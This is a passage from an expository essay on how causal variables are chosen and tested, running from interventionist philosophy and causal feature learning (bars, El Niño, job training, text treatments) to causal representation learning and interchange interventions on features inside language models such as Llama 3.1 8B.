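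Hoffmann-Kolss accepts some disjunctive variables, such as "eats apples or apple products", because everything this variable covers has the power to cause a rash in someone allergic to apples. Eating apples and taking no painkiller share no such power. She proposes that an intervention needs to be independent of a disjunctive variable only if the things the variable covers share a causal power relevant to the effect. She concludes that interventionism needs some metaphysics.

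Woodward's criteria count against Z even without a theory of causal powers. Setting Z to 1 has an ambiguous effect on the rash, since an apple causes one and withholding a painkiller may not. Z also fails independent fixability, because nobody can withhold the painkiller and also set Z to 0. However, Woodward offers the criteria as advice about which variables to choose, while his definition of an intervention applies to any variable. To block the argument, he would have to restrict the variables in the definition itself.

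### What the world contributes

Weinberger and colleagues give a reason to think the choice of variables isn't just a matter of preference. Causal reasoning works because the world has certain features, such as widespread independence, and some variables capture these features better than others. For example, a randomized trial would be impossible if everything were correlated with everything else, because it needs a source of variation, such as a coin toss, that is independent of the patients' health.

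Interventions, or things much like them, also occur without anyone's help. Parents often pass on gene variants for different traits independently. To learn what causes a disease, epidemiologists can therefore treat some variants as if they had been randomly assigned. Weinberger and colleagues also describe a gas in a rigid box surrounded by a heat bath. The bath sets the temperature, the box sets the volume, and the gas affects neither. In this setup, temperature and volume are causes of pressure. Ordinary equipment doesn't set twice the temperature plus the volume while holding the temperature plus twice the volume fixed.

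Intervening on one variable also doesn't usually require a finely tuned change to many separate things. This favors the particles' positions over C and D, because changing C alone requires such tuning. Weinberger and colleagues similarly favor an object's position and momentum over their sum and difference, because position and momentum are generally independent, while the sum and difference, they say, are dependent. But as with the particles, there is an exception when position and momentum are independent and normally distributed, because we can then choose units that make their sum and difference independent too.

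A system can also support two sets of variables. Suppose two identical pendulums hang side by side from a beam, with a weak spring between them. In small swings, the position of each pendulum affects the other, but the sum and difference of their positions oscillate at different frequencies and don't affect each other. We can intervene on a single pendulum by pushing it, or on the sum alone by shaking the beam, which moves both pendulums equally. The sum and difference give a sparser graph, but the individual positions are more useful to someone who wants to stop one pendulum from hitting a wall.

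Which causal relationships we can ignore also depends on the scale we are studying. Over five years, we can usually treat rainfall as affecting crop growth without being affected by it. Over a much longer period, farming may affect the climate. An investigator chooses the period, but the facts determine whether the influence of crops over that period is small enough to ignore.

Weinberger and colleagues argue that finer descriptions rarely show that a well-supported causal claim was false. For example, taking aspirin relieves headaches, whatever chemists discover about how it works. They make an exception for ambiguous variables such as total cholesterol, but point out that researchers can usually discover the ambiguity by experimenting further on the same variable, without a more detailed theory. Researchers still need some idea of the variable's components to choose those experiments.

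## Can a learning algorithm find variables that meet the criteria in raw data?

In an image, a brain recording or a weather map, a variable's components are all in the data, but they have far too many combinations to test one by one. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images. Researchers have therefore developed algorithms that propose candidate features, which are functions of the raw data that might be meaningful variables. Causal feature learning comes closest to Woodward's requirement of a single effect, because it groups possible states of the raw data by the effects they would have if someone set them.

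### Horizontal and vertical bars

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, introduce the method with an artificial example in which two hidden coin tosses determine which bars an image contains. Heads on the first toss adds a vertical bar, and heads on the second adds a horizontal bar. The other pixels are random. A horizontal bar makes a certain behavior more likely. Heads on the first toss also makes the behavior more likely, but not through the image.

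Suppose an animal presses a lever more often when it sees a horizontal bar. Whenever the first coin lands heads, the screen shows a vertical bar and a tone sounds, and the tone also makes the animal press more often. The vertical bar predicts pressing because it appears with the tone, but it has no effect on pressing. The probability of pressing is 0.1 with neither the tone nor a horizontal bar, 0.4 with only the tone, 0.6 with only a horizontal bar, and 0.9 with both.

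| Image | Probability of pressing when the image occurs naturally | Probability of pressing when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Setting the image changes the pixels but not the coins, so the tone still sounds half the time. Without a horizontal bar, the probability of pressing is then (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25, whether or not there is a vertical bar.

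Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for setting the image I to i, and reserve "do" for interventions on macro-variables. If T is the behavior, their definitions are:

- Two images i and j belong to the same observational class if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j).
- They belong to the same causal class if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).
- The visual cause of T is the variable whose values are the causal classes.

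The table shows four observational classes and two causal classes, so the visual cause is whether the image contains a horizontal bar. In other cases, the causal classes may have no simple description. The definitions assume that the behavior comes after the image and that the image doesn't depict the behavior, so the behavior can't cause the image.

The visual cause meets two of the three requirements for distinctive effects by construction. Each of its values has one effect on the behavior, because all images in a causal class have the same effect. Different values have different effects, because images with the same effect would be in the same class.

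An investigator can tell the effects of the visual cause apart from those of some variables, but not necessarily all. Chalupka and colleagues define a second variable, the spurious correlate, which distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. In this example, it is whether the image contains a vertical bar. Changing it alone never affects the behavior, so nobody could confuse its effects with those of the visual cause. But in some sets of images it may be impossible to change one of the two variables without changing the other, in which case they lack independent fixability. The definitions also don't ensure that the effects of the visual cause differ from those of variables outside the image, such as the tone.

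The single effect is also an average over the hidden causes. Suppose the animal presses at one image with probability 0.1 without the tone and 0.4 with it, and at another image with probability 0.4 without the tone and 0.1 with it. If the tone sounds half the time, the two images are in the same causal class, because the animal presses at each with an average probability of 0.25. They are in different classes in a laboratory where the tone never sounds. A learned variable may therefore need checking again when circumstances change.

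### The causal coarsening theorem

It would take too long to measure the effect of every image. The causal coarsening theorem reduces the number of experiments by using observational data. According to the theorem, images in the same observational class almost always belong to the same causal class. The causal classes are then a coarsening of the observational ones, which means that some observational classes may merge but none has to split. Chalupka and colleagues use this in four steps:

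1. Estimate from observational data how strongly each image predicts the behavior, and sort the images into observational classes.
2. Choose one image from each class, set it repeatedly, and record how often the behavior follows.
3. Assign the measured effect to every image in the class, and merge classes that have the same effect.
4. Train a neural network on the relabeled images to predict the effects of new ones.

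In the bar example, four experiments would be enough, however many pixels the images have.

The proof treats the system as a list of probabilities. The probabilities of the hidden causes, and of the behavior given each image and each state of those causes, determine the effect of every image. With these fixed, two images with different effects can predict the behavior equally well only if the remaining probabilities, those of each image given each state of the hidden causes, satisfy a polynomial equation. Some choices of the remaining probabilities don't satisfy it, so the solutions have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possibilities, just as a curve takes up no area on a page. There are only finitely many pairs of images, so all the exceptions together also have measure zero.

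An exception is easy to construct. Suppose the tone alone and the horizontal bar alone each make the animal press with probability 0.5, instead of 0.4 and 0.6. Pressing is then equally likely given an image with only a vertical bar or an image with only a horizontal bar, so the two kinds of image form one observational class. But setting the image to one with only a vertical bar leads to pressing with probability 0.3, and setting it to one with only a horizontal bar leads to pressing with probability 0.7. The algorithm would test one image and assign its effect to both kinds. Chalupka and colleagues say the vertical bar is as strongly correlated with the behavior as the horizontal bar. If that were exactly true, their own example would be an exception to the theorem.

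### How much the theorem establishes

The cases in which the theorem is useful have measure zero, just as the exceptions to it do. If we chose all the probabilities at random, no two images would predict the behavior equally well. Each image would be its own observational class, so the theorem would hold trivially and save no experiments. In their later study of El Niño, Chalupka and colleagues accept that the strict conditions for a non-trivial macro-variable have measure zero. They conclude that scientists who use macro-variables must be presupposing that such conditions hold at least approximately.

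So when two images predict the behavior equally well, we need to know why. They may differ only in irrelevant pixels, in which case they also have the same effect. Or a cause in one image may happen to balance a mere correlate in the other. The 2014 paper states the theorem for systems that share a given set of observational classes. This seems too strong, because once we know that the two kinds of single-bar image predict pressing equally well, it would take a further coincidence for them to have equal effects. A later version instead holds fixed which images have the same effect and which images are equally probable in every state of the hidden causes. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) quotes and extends this version.

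Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that a result about measure zero matters only if volume is a good guide to which systems we are likely to meet. Volume may not be a good guide if a system was designed, or evolved, to keep two influences in balance. Near-exceptions are also more common than exact ones. With probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the theorem would hold, but a researcher with limited data would probably still put the two kinds of image in one class.

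Chalupka and colleagues also say that the theorem guards against ambiguous variables such as total cholesterol. This is true if the records include HDL and LDL. In population A, the two ways of reaching medium total cholesterol are associated with different risks of heart disease, so they fall into different observational classes. But if the records include only total cholesterol, the method can't separate the two because the micro-states are missing.

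The experiments must also change the micro-state and nothing else. This is easy with pictures on a screen. It is much harder with the activity of thousands of neurons, and nobody can do it with the winds over an ocean.

### Tests on bars, digits and simulated neurons

To check what a network has learned, Chalupka and colleagues have it make the smallest change to an image that it predicts will alter the behavior, and then see whether the behavior changes. In the bar experiment, almost 40% of the first attempts failed even though the network had trained on correct causal labels, which shows that correct labels for natural images don't guarantee correct predictions about edited ones. The researchers added the altered images and their true effects to the training data and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, only about 6% of attempts failed, and the network had learned to add or remove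 horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones.

A second experiment used handwritten digits, and the behavior was a person's judgment of which digit an image showed. Ten networks, one for each digit, altered 1,000 images each. In every round, 200 people labeled the resulting 10,000 images, with five people judging each one. The networks became better at changing people's judgments, but they had to alter the images more, because turning a 9 into a 0, for example, means redrawing whole strokes.

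So far, the investigator has chosen the outcome in advance. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the method to find the effect variable as well. Two detailed outcomes belong to the same class if, for every input someone could set, the two are equally probable. In a simulation of 100 neurons, a horizontal bar usually made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse, and a vertical bar usually made the same neurons fire rhythmically. The other neurons often fired rhythmically too, whatever the image. The algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response from 10,000 simulated trials. The irrelevant rhythm did not affect its classification, though it would have misled a method that just grouped similar recordings. The researchers knew which features mattered and included 2,500 images of each kind. In a real experiment, they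 would have to hope that their images included the relevant features.

Kinney and Watson object that grouping by exact equality makes too many distinctions among causes and too few among effects. In their invented example, 2.6% of people who smoke Marlboro die before 50, compared with 2.4% of those who smoke other brands. The method puts Marlboro smokers in a separate group from other smokers, though for most purposes "smoker" would be enough. It also groups dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two are equally probable whatever a person smokes.

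They propose using a decision-maker's preferences instead. Two outcomes belong together if she values them equally, and two causes belong together if both are best for her or if neither is. This combines the two kinds of smoking, since not smoking is best, and keeps early and late deaths separate. But it would combine a slightly inferior drug with a lethal one whenever a third drug was better than both. The resulting variable would help her choose the best drug, but its value "not best" would have no single effect on survival. Grouping causes whose effects differ only slightly seems a better solution to the problem with brands, although it doesn't help with the ages of death.

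### El Niño

During an El Niño, the winds that normally blow from the east along the equator weaken, and the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. La Niña is the opposite phase. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016), Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues tested whether their method would find these states without information about when they had occurred. They used 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014, showing winds and sea surface temperatures averaged over a week.

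A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map. The algorithm then grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions, and grouped temperature maps by how often they occurred with each group of wind maps. The researchers asked for four groups of each. In one temperature group, about 75% of the weeks were more than 0.5°C warmer than normal in the region that the US weather agency uses to define El Niño. In another, about 85% were more than 0.5°C colder than normal. The warm (El Niño) group occurred only in weeks with unusually westerly winds near the equator, and in about a quarter of those weeks.

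A standard clustering method that grouped temperature maps by their appearance did worse, even with up to 16 groups. When the researchers shuffled the weeks, so that winds no longer corresponded to temperatures, every wind group led to nearly the same temperature probabilities and El Niño disappeared from the results. The relation between wind and temperature therefore seems to have been essential to finding El Niño.

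The method found a variable that climate scientists already used, which is good evidence that it can detect meaningful patterns but weak evidence that the variable has a single effect. Nobody experimentally changed the winds, though Chalupka and colleagues suggest doing so in a detailed climate model. The winds and the sea's temperature affect each other, but the researchers had proved their theorem only for systems without feedback. The algorithm also took a shortcut by comparing average temperatures instead of whole probability distributions, so it could have grouped together winds that produce the same average but different distributions.

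When set to find more groups, the algorithm split El Niño into subtypes, and some climate scientists also think there are several types. If these types affect rainfall differently, for example, then "El Niño" is an ambiguous cause of rainfall, as total cholesterol is of heart disease. Grouping temperature maps by their relation to the winds wouldn't reveal this ambiguity.

### Data about people

Huang and colleagues adapt the method to social science, where many variables are continuous. They divide a continuous outcome such as income into intervals and compare the probability of each interval, so the coarsening theorem still applies. But two groups could have different incomes within an interval. Huang and colleagues also prove that approximate groupings exist, in which any large enough part of a group is close to the group's average, though small parts can be very different from it.

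They applied the method to a U.S. job-training program that had assigned places at random. The outcome was the change in each person's income. When they set the algorithm to form two groups, one contained mostly younger people who had received training, and the other mostly older people who had not. The algorithm often put trained and untrained participants under 20 in the same group, which suggests that training made little difference to them. In a regression, people above the average age gained significantly more.

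Because the program assigned training at random, we can reasonably conclude that the effect of training varied with age. But nobody can move a 40-year-old into the group "young and trained". The groups help describe who benefited, but they aren't values of a variable that anyone could set.

In another dataset, 3,347 people had been randomly assigned to receive the *Washington Post*, the more conservative *Washington Times* or no newspaper. The original study estimated that both newspapers made readers slightly more liberal, though neither effect was statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced the readers' background characteristics with learned groups, the estimate for the *Times* changed direction, so each paper was now estimated to move readers towards its own politics. One might expect this result, but the estimates are so uncertain that the change could easily be due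 to chance.

### Finding treatments in texts

Political scientists often want to know the effect of some feature of a text, such as an attack on an opponent in a campaign advertisement. Fong and Grimmer developed a method to discover such features and then estimate their effects in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (2016). In one application, they used it on short biographies of political candidates, where a feature might be whether the candidate is a lawyer.

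*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers shouldn't discover features and estimate effects with the same data. In its hypothetical experiment on four people, the outcome is what each person writes about. With the treatment, the first two write about candidates' morals and the other two about polarization. Without it, the first two write about taxes and the other two about immigration. If a lottery assigns the treatment to the first two, the researcher sees only morals and immigration. If it assigns the treatment to the last two, she sees only taxes and polarization. Any other assignment of two people produces all four topics. The lottery therefore determines which variables she finds, so it isn't clear what effect her method is estimating. Using the same data for both steps could also let her search through possible features until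 one appeared to have an effect by chance.

Their solution is to split the data. The researcher uses one part to find features and write a codebook, which is a rule for determining which features each text has. She then applies the codebook unchanged to the other part and estimates the effects there. This also prevents a version of Sofia's mistake, since the researcher can't redefine the variable after she sees the results.

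A more basic problem, which splitting the data doesn't solve, is that a feature of a text rarely varies alone. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer point out that an experimenter can randomly assign texts to readers, but can assign a feature only by changing the text. Suppose attacks reduce turnout by 2 percentage points and an ominous tone reduces it by 4. If 80% of the advertisements with attacks are ominous, compared with 30% of the others, turnout will be 2 + 4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 4 points lower among people who see the advertisements with attacks. Attacks would then appear to have twice their actual effect, even in a perfectly randomized experiment.

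To attribute the difference to attacks, the researcher has to assume that the unmeasured features either don't affect the outcome or are unrelated to attacks. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments from two leading political science journals. In 29 of them, another feature of the text could have been responsible for the result. In 47, each treatment condition used only one text, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for other texts with the same feature.

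Using many texts for each condition helps with both problems, because the researcher can measure further features and adjust for them. Fong and Grimmer ran an experiment of this kind twice and found that information about American legal commitments substantially increased support for protesters in Hong Kong. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose having a language model produce the texts. They use the model's internal representation of each text to estimate and adjust for a "deconfounder", which summarizes the text's other features. Neither method works if two features always occur together.

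Even perfect adjustment gives only a feature's average effect across the other features that accompany it. Suppose an attack lowers turnout when the advertisement is serious and raises it when the advertisement is funny. Then "contains an attack" has no single effect on turnout, and its average effect depends on what share of the advertisements are funny.

### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning assumes that a few hidden variables, such as the positions of objects in a room, generated the raw data through an unknown mixing function, such as a camera. It aims to recover those variables and the causal graph connecting them. The variables are identifiable if the data determine them, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

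Observational data are generally not enough, for the same reason that independence didn't single out the positions of the two particles. If two hidden variables Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then so are

Z₁′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

Z₂′ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2.

Any image that is a function of the old pair is also a function of the new pair, so we couldn't choose between the pairs however many images we had. If the mixing function were linear, having hidden variables that weren't normally distributed would help. But if the mixing function can be any smooth function, the problem affects all continuous distributions, because we can stretch each variable until it is normally distributed and then mix them as before.

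Experimental data can help us choose between the two descriptions. Suppose we also have images from an experiment that raised the mean of Z₁ by 1 and left Z₂ unchanged. In the other description, the means of Z₁′ and Z₂′ both shifted by about 0.71. If we know that the experiment changed only one variable, we can reject the pair Z₁′ and Z₂′.

In general, we need an intervention on every hidden variable. With only the experiment on Z₁, we couldn't rule out a description that replaces Z₂ with B = Z₁ + Z₂ and has an arrow from Z₁ to B. Changing Z₁ would then change B as an effect, which is consistent with an intervention on Z₁ alone. An intervention on Z₂ rules out this description if we know that the intervention made its target independent of everything else. B would still be correlated with Z₁ after such an intervention, so B can't have been the target. If we didn't know this about the intervention,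 we could describe the experiment as changing how B depends on Z₁.

Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Chandler Squires and others, which shows that if the mixing function is linear and each intervention cuts one hidden variable off from its causes, the data identify the variables up to their order and scale. For nonlinear mixing, even strong assumptions usually identify the variables only up to their order and a smooth re-expression of each one, such as replacing a length with its logarithm. Other methods rely on changes over time, on several views of the same scene, or on stronger assumptions about the mixing.

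These results assume that each experiment changes only one hidden variable, so the variables an algorithm recovers depend on which experiments are run. Suppose LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, and the raw data contain information about both. If one drug changes only LDL and another changes only HDL, the algorithm can recover LDL and HDL. But if one drug changes only their sum (total cholesterol) and another changes only their difference, it will recover the sum and the difference. Predictions based on those variables would be correct for these two drugs, but a later drug that changed only LDL would change both variables.

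### What identifiability leaves unsettled

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a correctly identified model can still make false predictions. In their example, A causes B, and each unit of A raises B by half a unit on average. An algorithm gets data from ordinary conditions, from an action that raises A by one unit on average, and from an action that sets B independently of A. If the data are a linear mixture of A and B, this is enough to identify both variables up to order and scale. Suppose a new action then raises both A and B by one unit on average. If this counts as an intervention on A, the model predicts that B will rise by only half a unit.

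Explaining every failed prediction by saying that the new action also intervened on B would repeat Sofia's mistake. A guarantee about new actions therefore requires assumptions about all the actions people might take, as well as those in the training data.

Jørgensen and colleagues also question the aim of recovering the one true set of hidden variables. If a model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on single variables, it still does so when its variables are reordered or re-expressed, and neither version is more causal. Other variables, perhaps at another level of detail, may work equally well. They suggest calling a set of variables a causal representation if some causal model of it correctly predicts the effects of the interventions of interest, given a stated rule for which actions count as which interventions.

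This definition is easy to satisfy. A single variable that always equals zero meets it, because no action changes that variable and a model can predict this perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore suggest further criteria, including that people should be able to carry out the interventions, that each variable should have its own intervention, and that the variables should preserve most of the information in the data or help with a chosen task. The first two resemble Woodward's criteria of practical manipulability and independent fixability. Preserving information can conflict with causal feature learning, which discards every detail that makes no difference to the outcome.

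## Do features found inside a neural network have distinctive effects?

Researchers also look for meaningful variables inside trained neural networks. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into the next. A language model does this for every word or word fragment in a text, and its last layer gives a probability for each word that could come next. A researcher can record every activation, set any of them to a chosen value and run the network again on the same input. The two runs differ only in that change and its effects, so confounding is a much smaller problem than in medicine.

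A candidate feature is a function of many activations, and many patterns of activation give it the same value. As with total cholesterol, setting the feature to a given value may therefore have different effects on the output, depending on which pattern produces that value. Researchers also have to decide which changes to the activations count as setting the feature, and check that those changes don't alter other features.

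### Finding a feature and changing it

The simplest candidate feature is the activation of a single neuron. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for directions in the space of a layer's activations. If h is the list of activations in a layer and r is a direction of length 1, the feature's value is r·h, a weighted sum of the activations. Several directions at right angles to one another span a subspace, which can represent a more complicated feature.

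Distributed alignment search finds a subspace of a network's activations that corresponds to a variable the researcher chose in advance. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that contains the variable and that the network may be using. The method then adjusts the subspace until changing the activations within it alters the network's output in the same way as changing the variable alters the algorithm's output.

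A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a hypothesis of this kind. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from just a few of them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses one with 65,536 directions. This autoencoder scores every direction, keeps the 20 with the highest scores and adds them up, weighted by their scores. Researchers guess what a direction represents from the texts in which its score is high.

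There are three common ways to change a feature:

- Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations.
- Ablation removes the feature, for example by setting it to zero.
- An interchange copies the feature's value from one run to another. The researcher runs the network on a donor input and a recipient input, and replaces the recipient's value with the donor's.

If the columns of a matrix R are the directions of the subspace, an interchange changes the recipient's activations to

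h_recipient + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh_recipient).

Everything at right angles to the subspace keeps its original value.

These experiments are necessary because a feature, like a barometer reading, can predict an outcome without affecting it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the limits of such experiments with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse more often, those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. But this doesn't show that they are the only mechanism behind refusal, or that changing them would still work on a new kind of prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

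### The interchange test

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding features on a shared set of tasks and networks. One task is adding two-digit numbers. The hypothesized algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. It is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but copy the carry from 30 + 47, it gives 32 instead of 42. The network agrees with the algorithm on this pair if it also outputs 32 when we copy the candidate feature's value from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree.

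An interchange sets a feature only to values that it takes for some actual input, and this restriction can determine whether the feature has a single effect. A small network adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It should output "yes" if the inputs match within both pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), or within neither. It computes a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|, and outputs "yes" if |a − b| ≤ 0.99(a + b).

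For actual inputs, a is either 0 (the first pair matches) or 1 (it doesn't), and the network always gives the right output. Suppose a researcher instead sets a to 0.001 while b is 1. Since a isn't zero, we might describe the first pair as not matching, in which case the output should be "yes". But the network outputs "no", because 0.999 is greater than 0.991. "Not matching" therefore has a single effect if we allow only values that inputs can produce, and more than one if we allow any value. The narrower range seems right for explaining how the network normally works, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to steer the network, because steering can produce values that no input does.

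### Does each value have one effect?

To test for a single effect, researchers can set a feature to the same value in different contexts and by different methods. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) does this with the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. A typical question is what color coconuts are, with four colors labeled X, C, P and A as the options. The candidate feature is the position of the correct option. If the donor's correct option is fourth, copying its position to the recipient should make the network answer with the recipient's fourth label, A.

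They trained subspaces on questions with the original letters, and then changed the labels without retraining. With lowercase letters in both prompts, the network gave the predicted answer for every pair. When only the donor had digits as labels, it did so for 92% to 96% of pairs. But when the recipient had digits, it did so for only 45% to 49%, although it answered 95% of such questions correctly without intervention. The network must therefore use something besides this subspace to answer questions with digits. The subspace has a predictable effect in prompts with letters, but testing only those prompts would not have revealed the exception.

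The result also depends on how much the researcher changes at once. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) took a network that recognizes handwritten digits, kept the 256 of the 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most, and tested whether the smaller network responded to interchanges in the same way as the original. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being included in the interchange, but in 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee therefore recommends stating the range of inputs and interventions that a score covers, and reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

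Chance can also mislead researchers, particularly if they watch the results and stop when the score looks good. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of tests beforehand. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval for each sample size such that, with a chosen probability, all the intervals contain the true score. With the milder swaps, 64 tests were enough to show that the smaller network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, while a cruder method needed 1,141. Researchers who try many features or layers and report the best one need a stricter standard. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted probability of error by the number of candidates they tried.

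Better statistics make an average more precise, but a high average doesn't rule out exceptions. If 1% of interchanges fail, the failures may be scattered at random, or they may all involve a kind of input that becomes common later. Asiaee also points out that a precise score doesn't show that the researcher has chosen the right variable.

### Do different values have different effects?

The interchange test also shows whether the output changes with the feature's value as the algorithm predicts. The table gives Mueller and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, as the percentage of interchanges that produced the predicted output. Each figure is for the best layer, which makes every method look somewhat better.

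| Variable | Subspace from alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Position of the correct option | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |
| City's continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| City's country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| City's language | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |

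The perfect scores in the first row are not very informative. Copying all the activations from a late layer transfers the donor's answer, so a method can pass without isolating anything. The position of the correct option is a harder test, because the donor's answer is wrong for the recipient if their labels differ. Alignment search does much better on it than the other methods. Muratore and Mathis found that a random subspace scores 33%.

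Alignment search has the advantage of training on the hypothesized algorithm. The autoencoder features were learned without it, though the researchers used it to select among them. But the selected neurons also did better than the autoencoder features in every row, which is disappointing for a method meant to find more meaningful units than neurons. The result concerns variables that people had already thought of, so autoencoders may still be useful for discovering new ones.

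No method did well on the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have this variable, or may represent it in a way that directions can't capture.

A feature's value is whatever the network has computed, which may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues use only questions that the network answers correctly, so their scores don't cover its mistakes. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on a network's own answers to science questions and another on the correct answers. When the network had got the donor question wrong, an interchange transferred its wrong answer in 86% of cases with the first subspace and 72% with the second. A subspace trained only on correct answers may therefore be a less accurate measure of what the network has computed.

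Interchanges can't test values that no donor has, so Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that sets the position of the correct option without a donor. The network gave the requested answer 95% of the time. They could also request a mixture, such as equal probabilities for two options. On average, only about 10% of the probability then ended up on the wrong options, compared with 44% without any intervention. The position feature thus seems to give fairly fine control. In the addition task, however, the controller produced the requested carry only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

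### Does changing a feature leave other features alone?

The questions about cities test whether features have separate effects. Copying a city's continent should change the network's answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language. The answer should stay the same in half the tests, so an intervention with no effect would score about 50%. Compared with that baseline, the 83% score for the continent is reasonable, and the 64% score for the country is only modest.

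Interference is hard to avoid when a dictionary has far more directions than the layer has activations, because the directions can't all be at right angles. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, adding 10 units of one feature raises the reading of the other by 1. Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this interference by training an autoencoder with a penalty on the squares of these dot products. They then fixed its dictionary, inserted it halfway through a small language model and partly retrained the model around it.

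The test used 12 features that seemed to represent men's names, and 30 mathematical word problems about men. Swapping every name for every other name in every problem gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 62% of the time without the penalty and 75% with the strongest penalty. The model solved about as many problems with the strongest penalty as without it.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. The share of the original wording that remained after the swap rose only from 76.3% to 77.3%, and with milder penalties it fell. The name of the person in a word problem also doesn't affect the solution, so the test doesn't show whether one could change a feature that affects the calculation without disturbing the rest. Since Miller and colleagues partly retrained the model, their results suggest how to build a network with more separable features, but they don't suggest that ordinary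 networks have them.

In one case, researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that usually responds to aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman, and still worked out correctly that he writes 624 pages of letters a year. The same feature can thus lead the model to write about a fish tank in one context and a superhero in another, so we can predict its effect only if we take the context into account.

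### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence, because it set the same variable in several ways. The study examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It found that the network adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The network uses the same method for weekdays and hours. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, but the network does not answer by moving around this circle.

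They first used alignment search to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before a block of neurons in layer 18, interchanges on the two inputs worked more than 95% of the time. For example, copying the starting month from a question about October into "two months after April" made the network answer "December". Just after that block, interchanges on the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while interchanges on the answer began to work almost perfectly. The network therefore seems to combine the inputs in that block.

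If the result at that point is an ordinary sum, the same result should work when copied into a different task. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the network answer "February". Such copying worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the network answers correctly without any intervention. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made the network output 14. Even when the network had answered a question about months wrongly, copying its result into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so many of its mistakes must come from converting the sum to a month.

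Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so someone interested only in months could merge them into one value. But they have different effects when copied into an addition problem, where the network outputs 9 for one and 21 for the other.

After an interchange from months to addition, the network sometimes output 114 instead of the expected 14. In over 60% of cases, the output was either the expected sum or that sum plus 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the network never needs to represent hundreds when it reasons about months. If so, the copied value sets the last two digits but not the hundreds digit, so copying it counts as an ambiguous manipulation of the full number.

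The network represents a sum by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, and on a circle with period 2, all even numbers do. Feucht and colleagues trained simple formulas to read off

sin(2πs/T) and cos(2πs/T)

from the activations, where s is the sum and T the period. This worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, whereas the natural periods of weekdays, months and hours are 7, 12 and 24. They then used the formulas, trained only on addition, to change the sum in other tasks. When they changed the sum from 7 to 6 in "four months after March", the answer should shift from July to June, and on the whole the answers did follow the new sum.

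However, they had to make these features ten times as large as usual. With both the interchanges and the steering, each sum leads to the same answer, but the two methods require changes of different sizes. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the circles may not fully determine what happens in later layers.

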